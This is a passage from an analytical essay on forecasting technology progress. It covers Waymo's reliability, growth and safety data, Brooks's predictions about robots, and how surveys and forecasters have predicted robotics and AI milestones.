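| 90% | 10 | 35% | 14.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 90% | 11.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99.9% | 4.9 |
| 99.9997% | 300,000 | 99.997% | 0 |

A car that completed 99% of miles without a failure would complete about 90% of ten-mile trips without one, but it would still need nearly 12 more doublings in reliability. That would take 19 years at the 20 months per doubling that METR estimated for Tesla's software. Pass/fail results near 100% made it hard to see how much work remained, just as results near zero had made it hard to see early progress in the DARPA races.

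Google's test results briefly made the remaining work look quick. In its reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the company's test drivers took over from the software once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 5,128 miles in 2016, so the distance was doubling about every six months. Had that continued, it would have passed 300,000 miles in mid-2019, in time for Urmson's son. The actual figure rose only to 5,596 miles in 2017 and about 11,000 in 2018. The series is a crude measure, because takeovers aren't crashes and companies have some discretion over which ones they report, but anyone who fitted an exponential to the first two points would have been far too optimistic.

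Rare events also take time to find. The company's cars drove about 636,000 miles autonomously in California in 2016, so they could easily have gone the year without meeting a situation that arises once in a million miles. A fleet that drives six million miles a week meets it about six times each week. Many difficult cases therefore appear only after a company has expanded, when its mistakes affect paying passengers.

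A single accident could also end a programme. Uber suspended testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and sold its self-driving division in 2020. In 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

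### Waymo's growth

Waymo expanded slowly at first and then very fast. The table combines the company's announcements with counts of its vehicles from recalls.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Metro areas | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | 2 | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 | – |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | 6 | Over 3,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 | – |
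| June 2026 | No new figure | 11 | Nearly 3,900 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | 15 | 4,488 |

The ride figures for 2023 come from *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (Harvey, 2025), and those for 2024 from *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh). *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs) gives the figures for April 2025 and March 2026, and Waymo (2026) covers February. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, quotes the November wording. The final fleet count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the number of areas from *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

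Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months from May 2023 to April 2025, then took 11 months to double again. Waymo has not announced a higher figure since March 2026. Its announced figures are round numbers and probably minimums, so short-term changes in them mean little. Sacra, which tracks private companies, puts rides at 450,000 a week in December 2025, which is higher than the figure Waymo gave two months later.

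Extrapolating the five-month doubling from April 2025 would have led to a forecast of 3.5 million rides a week by November 2026, while adding the past year's gain again would have led to one of about 600,000. FutureSearch estimates that the actual number was between 550,000 and 700,000, so the linear forecast was far closer. Waymo had been aiming for a million a week by the end of the year.

California's regulator publishes more precise data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026. This was 50% more than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months, but only 8% more than the previous peak in April. Miles grew much faster than rides, because 47.9% of the miles from July to September had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand,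 or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas. Anyone who measured adoption by miles would have seen rapid growth in a quarter when rides fell by 3%.

Waymo's share of US driving is still tiny. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, a distance Americans cover in about 45 minutes. FutureSearch puts the pace in late November at six million miles a week, or about 310 million a year, while Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year. Reaching 1% of US driving would take almost seven more doublings, or about six years if each takes 11 months and about 11 years if each takes 20.

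### The safety record

Where Waymo does operate, its record is good. For those 271.3 million miles, the company reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The estimate for human drivers comes from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The company corrects for unreported human crashes when it compares all injuries but not when it compares serious ones, so it may slightly underestimate how many serious crashes human drivers would have had.

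Waymo's own researchers designed this comparison, though journals have peer-reviewed the methods and the crash data are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did its own analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's rivals don't publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so nobody can do the same analysis for them.

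Deaths are too rare for a confident comparison. The United States has about one road death per 87 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive some 260 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than average. In 2024, the safety researcher Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years to drive that far at its rate at the time. Waymo's rate increased, and it got there within about two years. But at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, in January 2025. Allowing for one death raises the requirement to about 410 million miles. Koopman told The New Republic that it would take a billion miles to know.

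He also noted that most of the data come from places with good driving conditions. That limits any claim about snow, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with human drivers in Phoenix or Los Angeles, who drive in the same weather.

Waymo's driverless mileage seems to have grown exponentially while its safety relative to human drivers stayed about the same. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, found 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with 82% fewer over 271.3 million. The early figure depends on about three crashes, so it could be well off.

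### Staff, regulators and cost

Waymo's cars still need a lot of help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California from July to September in which remote staff assisted a car, or about one every 200 miles. By that measure, the cars drive about 99.5% of miles alone, which is not much better than the 99% in the table. They can carry passengers safely because most of their failures are harmless, with the car stopping and a person telling it what to do. Brooks adds that Waymo also has customer agents and pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. The rate of remote assistance per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so for now remote assistance is growing as fast as the miles driven.

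Some failures are dangerous, and a few have been hard to fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars after several had driven into construction zones. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closure, on US Route 101, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

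A week later, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Levy and Murnane's example from 22 years earlier had also included a traffic policeman. Federal investigators were also asking why Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this.

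Every car runs much the same software, so a mistake one car makes can recur across the fleet, and a regulator can reasonably stop all the cars because of mistakes by a few. Human drivers make their mistakes separately. Shared software also lets one good update improve every car at once.

Cheaper parts removed only one obstacle. The New Republic reports that laser sensors cost more than $50,000 each a decade ago and as little as $200 now in China. If those sensors are comparable, the price has halved about every 15 months. But a company still has to buy, clean, charge and repair the cars, and persuade each city to allow them. The article also cites an S&P Global Mobility forecast that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the US light vehicle market in 2035.

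### Brooks's ten-year rule

In 2024, Brooks wrote that he had "rarely seen" a technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. He reasoned that engineers need that time to find out how a method fails before they let a robot work alone. Driverless cars are a reasonable test of this claim, but the result depends on which demonstration the ten years are counted from.

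| Demonstration | Year | Years until Waymo's public service in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's freeway car near Munich | 1987 | 33 |
| DARPA's second desert race | 2005 | 15 |
| DARPA's contest in traffic | 2007 | 13 |
| Brooks's own ride on Highway 101 | 2012 | 8 |

The last row is less of an exception than it seems. Brooks rode on a freeway in 2012, but Waymo didn't offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025, 13 years later. The company has since withdrawn them, partly because of events on the same highway.

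Deep learning is a better counterexample. It won over image-recognition researchers in 2012, and Waymo's cars were using it to recognise objects when the public service opened eight years later. A new technique may reach the road faster when engineers can add it to a system they already know how to test. This example doesn't refute a rule about what happens "rarely", but one technology can't confirm the rule either. Waymo is also the company that succeeded, while Ford's car without a steering wheel still hasn't arrived.

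### Driving and humanoid robots

Understanding AI quotes the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who wrote that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. If robotics followed the same timeline, the first limited public service would arrive around 2031, and humanoids would do only a tiny share of physical work in 2037. The analogy's value depends on whether robot manipulation faces the same obstacles as self-driving cars did.

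A few of Agility Robotics' humanoids in the field began to fall over whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg was flexing, and after thousands of steps the movement could disconnect a cable. A short demonstration would not have revealed this. Unitree's G1 can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down, so it is idle for at least 40% of the time. The purchase price of the robot has usually been well under half the cost of deploying it.

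In other ways humanoids have an easier start. A driverless taxi has to handle whatever happens on its route from the first day, whereas a company can start a humanoid on one job in a fenced area. Many of a robot's mistakes also do little harm, such as a badly folded towel. Such a robot can earn money if it succeeds 99% of the time, while a car that crashed once every hundred miles would never be allowed on the road.

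General housework would be a harder problem for a robot than driving is. Driving is a single task with a few controls, done on roads built to common standards, and the car has to avoid touching anything. Housework involves many tasks, and nearly all of them require touching things. Human-driven cars with cameras can also record how people drive, while there is no equally direct record of how people use their hands.

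Waymo's experience suggests asking what happens when a robot gets stuck. A robot on wheels can stop and wait for remote help, as a driverless taxi does. Most legged humanoids have to keep balancing, so one that loses power falls on whatever is beside it. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures for this reason. 1X, which plans to put light, compliant humanoids into homes by the end of 2026, says families with young children can't take part in its tests.

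## How accurate have forecasts of robotics and AI progress been?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress in robotics and AI, sometimes in the same survey. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, but no company has yet shown a robot that can. The researchers didn't expect AI to match the best entrants in a university mathematics contest until 2050, but it has probably done so already.

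Forecasts that gave dates only partly support the popular view that observers underestimate how well AI will score on tests and overestimate how soon people will use it. Robots that handle objects have lagged behind forecasts even in the laboratory, while AI revenue in 2025 grew faster than one group of forecasters expected.

### Laundry, LEGO and a five-kilometre race

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, the researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Between 24 and 52 of them answered about each task. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into one date per task, by which the group thought AI had an even chance of being able to do it.

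| Task | Condition | Even chance by | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Not met |
| Assembling LEGO | Any set, from pieces and instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | Late 2024 | No known success |
| School history essay | Earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | Early 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
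| 5 km race | A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners through city streets | Early 2028 | Met in substance in April 2026 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | As good as the best human entrants | 2050 | Probably met |

Folding robots work, but more slowly than people. For LEGO, the best evidence is indirect. In February 2026, Epoch AI still listed inserting small objects among the tasks that robots could do only under severe constraints in a laboratory. Nobody has staged the exact race in the survey, but the robot that won the Beijing half-marathon averaged just under 12 minutes per five kilometres, which is faster than any person has run a single five kilometres.

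The Putnam verdict is inferred from results at a similar contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July 2026. A year earlier, the best models had all failed its hardest problem. The Olympiad is for school students and the Putnam is for undergraduates, but both use problems that have known solutions and that most of the strong students who attempt them fail to solve.

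The researchers predicted success too early for manual tasks and too late for legged movement and mathematics. These are too few tasks to show whether the researchers were too optimistic overall. Each forecast gave the date by which success had an even chance, so about half of the dates should pass without success even if the forecasts were well calibrated.

Levermore (2023) scored the survey's forecasts nearly seven years after the researchers made them. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21. The score would have been worse if all their predicted waiting times had been 1.5 times as long (0.26) or shorter by the same factor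 (0.29). By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected nine tasks to be done by then, and ten were.

The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. If the score covers all 32 tasks, someone who gave each task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Choosing 31% would have required knowing the total in advance, so the researchers did well to get the total nearly right, but their forecasts for individual tasks added very little beyond that.

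Even the total may have been luck. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that in the next survey, from 2022, experts thought AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months. The commenter thought at least one other task had clearly been done before the survey came out.

### How wording changes the dates

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked a different sample of researchers about some of the same tasks in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). These are the median answers.

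| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling IKEA furniture | 3 years | 5.5 years | 10 years | 20 |
| Assembling LEGO | 4 years | 9 years | 14 years | 17 |
| Folding laundry | 3 years | 10 years | 15 years | 19 |

Respondents as a group gave robots an even chance of assembling IKEA furniture by about 2025, but by early 2026 robots had managed only parts of the job. The even-chance date for laundry was about 2029, seven years later than in the 2016 survey. The groups were tiny, and their answers varied widely. At least one person answered zero years for laundry even at 90% probability, implying that robots could already do it, while another answered 30 years. AI Impacts cautions in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, which makes much of their data hard to compare with the other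 surveys.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reused the 2016 survey wording in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, the forecast dates moved later for 15 and earlier for three. Part of this shift is automatic and isn't evidence that researchers had been too optimistic, because the survey asks how many years away a task is, so nobody can give a date in the past. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020. In 2022, they had to give a later date whether or not AI had already reached that level.

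Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers' forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier. Researchers still gave laundry at least an even chance of being automated within ten years.

Wording has a larger effect on forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work. In 2023, half the participants gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The others gave the probability that it would exist after a set number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. The date was also later when participants were asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every task, at 2116 instead of 2047. That 69-year gap between two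 nearly identical questions is far larger than the 13-year change in the forecast for tasks since the 2022 survey, from 2060 to 2047.

The later surveys also count a task as "feasible" when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so if no laboratory tries, we may not know whether the task is feasible. This definition makes the race forecast look even later, since a robot may have been feasible a year or more before a company built one. It does little to excuse the researchers' laundry forecast, because several companies have been trying hard to automate laundry.

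### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026, he judged that they had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. In mid-2026, he marked seven more as settled, some of them 18 months before their dates, leaving 19 open.

Two of the seven predictions were about robots. He had predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028, and he gave the same date for robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He now considers both predictions safe because there has been no real visible progress in eight of the ten years he allowed. That argument is risky in general, because pass/fail results can hide steady progress.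 His conclusion is probably still right, because eighteen months is very little time to develop, test and deploy a robot that lifts frail people.

Most of Brooks's predictions about robots give a "no earlier than" date but no latest date. The exception is dexterous hands, which he expects between 2030 and 2040. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the robot arrives any time from that date on, or never arrives, so someone who had said in 2018 that none of these robots would ever exist would have the same record so far. Brooks doesn't always read his own predictions this literally. He thinks his dates for a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home, no earlier than 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one, are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one, even though a delay can't make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong.

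People who grade their own predictions can also apply definitions inconsistently. In 2018 Brooks meant taxis that drove with no human help at all. He now counts cars with remote assistance when grading his prediction that such services wouldn't reach 50 big American cities before 2028. This makes the prediction easier to refute, though it will very likely still hold. He also predicted that no driverless taxi would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major city before 2032, even within a limited area. If cars with remote assistance count there too, Waymo has a strong claim to have proved him wrong already, although Brooks could answer that a Waymo recently failed to take him to his house. An independent judge would have to apply the same definition to both predictions.

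Brooks's spaceflight section has a simpler inconsistency. He opens it by claiming that events have confirmed two predictions, one of which was that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026. A few paragraphs later, he concedes that he was too optimistic.

Brooks also acknowledges that he didn't foresee SpaceX's success in launching so many Falcon 9 rockets, though he had made no specific forecast about it. The company had launched 46 when he made his predictions and 582 eight years later, so the total had doubled about every 2.2 years. The Falcon 9 shows that hardware deployment can grow quickly for years, although it seldom does.

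Outside judges can rate predictions much more harshly than the forecasters themselves do. Kurzweil reviewed the predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong found about as many of them wrong as right, and judged most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 wrong.

Moravec made a clearer robot forecast in *Scientific American* in 1999. He predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots the size of a person that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Small robots were vacuuming floors within three years, but taking out the garbage was still an unsolved laboratory problem in 2026. Moravec had based his dates on the growth of computing power. That computing power became available, but the lack of it turned out not to be the main obstacle.

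### Forecasts of AI time horizons

Software forecasts have more often been too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about METR's time horizons at 80% success. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecast for the end of 2026 and the year by which the group gave an eight-hour horizon an even chance of being reached.

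The two answers can show what kind of growth each group expected. The middle columns of this table show when the horizon would reach eight hours if the growth a group expected for 2026 continued, either at the same percentage rate or by the same number of hours each year.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same percentage growth | Eight hours at the same absolute growth | Group's forecast for eight hours |
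|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' two answers fit a straight line. The experts and the public expected less than a straight line, so treating exponential growth as linear can't fully explain their answers. They seem to have expected growth to slow down, as people do when they damp a trend. (The medians don't necessarily come from the same person, so this describes each group rather than any one forecaster.)

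The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 implies that horizons double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. If they doubled about every four months, as they have more recently, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The survey was still open on 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, so only some participants could have known about that result.

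Forecasters who expect exponential growth can still guess too low. Ajeya Cotra, the METR employee whose January forecasts soon looked too conservative, explains her reasoning in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40. A few weeks later METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her end-of-year estimate to over 100 hours.

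Cotra's January median implied a doubling about every six months, and her February guess implied one about every three and a half months. The January forecast was for the end of December, so strictly it hasn't failed yet. She changed her mind partly because of one noisy measurement, but also because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had written programs, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

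Cotra also doubts that the scale will keep its meaning. Most projects that would take one person a month can be split into shorter pieces, unlike an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without the AI getting better at any single piece. She expects this to work only partly, because planning the division also takes skill.

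Forecasts are easier to judge when the test has a definite answer. *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would solve the Olympiad's hardest problem, and AI did so decisively. It also predicted that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure or visual novel that the forecaster would rank with particular favourites. Two AI models acting as judges agreed that nobody had achieved this yet, but the test depended on the forecaster's own taste.

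### AI 2027 and the forecasts for 2025

People who take exponential growth seriously can also expect too much. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. When they later graded the early part of the scenario, they found that events had moved more slowly than it described. Their views have kept changing since, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The grade covers only the scenario's first year, and the main prediction isn't due yet.

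The website AI Digest ran a broader test by surveying people's forecasts for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, about half the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered effects on the world, including revenue, cyberattacks and public opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

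This contradicts the popular view that observers generally underestimated test scores and overestimated use. If that view were right, these forecasters should have predicted benchmark scores that were too low and revenue that was too high. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, since a company can raise prices or sign customers who barely use the product, but it shows that people are paying.

The survey's participants may also be unusual. Epoch AI thinks the questions reflect a worldview like that of *AI 2027*, which probably attracts people who already expect fast progress. Their benchmark forecasts were about right in a year when growth was fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who were chosen differently and asked about a different year, gave forecasts that were too low. Neither group is a representative sample of observers.

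Software is also easier to deploy than robots. Brooks points out that another copy costs nothing to manufacture and can run on existing machines. He thinks software still typically takes 20 years or more to spread, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Robot companies face the same problem and also have to build the robots.

### Humanoid deadlines and humanoid money

Most forecasts of humanoid deployment come from the companies that make the robots. In April 2024, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus would be doing useful tasks in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and might be on sale to others by the end of 2025. He called these dates guesses. In January 2025, he expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus robots that year and put them to useful work. A year later, he said Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing a material amount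 of work in the factories. Tesla hadn't sold any to outside customers.

These are clear cases of expecting too much, but they are weak evidence of how people in general perceive progress, because Musk and the car executives of 2015 and 2016 had something to sell. Sceptics have interests too, such as Brooks, whose current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some of the same work.

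Forecasters who don't sell robots have also been wrong, but in a different way. The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* counts this prediction as wrong, because investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion of the 2025 total at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. Without Figure's round, investment would still have risen, but to at most about $2 billion.

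State of AI may yet prove right to doubt customer demand, but it wrongly assumed that investors would wait for customers. Investors were betting that the models behind chatbots would lead to general-purpose robots, and they were willing to fund years of development first. State of AI now recommends specifying whether a robotics forecast is about technical capability, repeat purchases, the economics of each robot or willingness to invest.

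That advice would have helped with many of the forecasts above. A humanoid company can hit its fundraising target, miss its delivery date and improve its robot's hands in the same year, so people can cite its fundraising to show that observers were too pessimistic or its deliveries to show that they were too optimistic.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

The way people collect forecasts can make forecasters seem to underestimate progress on tests and overestimate deployment. Once a milestone has been reached, you can check every forecast of it, including those that predicted too late a date. Until then, the only forecasts you can call wrong are those whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. Anyone who compares benchmarks that AI has beaten with robots that haven't arrived will therefore find underestimates of progress for the benchmarks but only overestimates for the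 robots, even if forecasters were equally good at predicting both.

Memorable failures make it harder to judge how accurate forecasts have been. Suppose 100 perfectly calibrated people each give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 20 will still miss, perhaps ten by underestimating AI and ten by overestimating it, so a writer looking for either error can find ten people to quote. The AI Impacts surveys avoid much of this problem because the researchers chose the tasks in advance and asked hundreds of people about them. Reviews by people who volunteer to revisit their own forecasts don't avoid it, because most forecasters never conduct such reviews.

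None of these records isolates exponential growth bias as the cause of an error, and neither did Meikle's experiments on attitudes to AI. The bias would make forecasts too low, but so would trend damping, belief in a barrier ahead, an outdated doubling time or ignorance of the latest results.

There is some evidence that researchers forecast later dates than they would if they assumed progress would continue at its past average pace. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If a researcher had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered a fifth of the distance, the area would need another 20 years at the same average pace. The median estimate calculated this way was 19 years. When asked directly, the researchers gave 24 years for machines to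 do every task better than people, and 93 years for machines to do every occupation better. Yet 60% of them thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% thought it had been slower.

The comparison is loose because a machine that can do everything depends on progress in the slowest area. Still, if these researchers' main mistake was to assume linear progress, their direct forecasts should have been closer to 19 years than to 93.

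An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could give groups of forecasters the same record of real progress, shown to one group as a plain chart, to another as a logarithmic chart and to a third as a doubling time, and later compare their forecasts with what happened. If people did better only when they could see the exponential, that would be evidence of the bias. If they still expected growth to slow, damping would be the better explanation. The experiment would need to cover many technologies, including some that stalled.

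### A robot question still open

For years, the forecasting website Metaculus has hosted a question about the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass for human in conversation, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when it has suitable robot hardware. The model car requirement makes the question partly a robotics forecast.

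Grace and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By July 2026 it was slightly later, at October 2032, although AI had improved enormously on written tests since 2025. Metaculus doesn't ask forecasters which condition they expect to be met last, so the model car is only a plausible reason for the delay. That explanation would fit the record since 2016, because AI reached the mathematics milestone much sooner than researchers expected but still hasn't reached the LEGO one.
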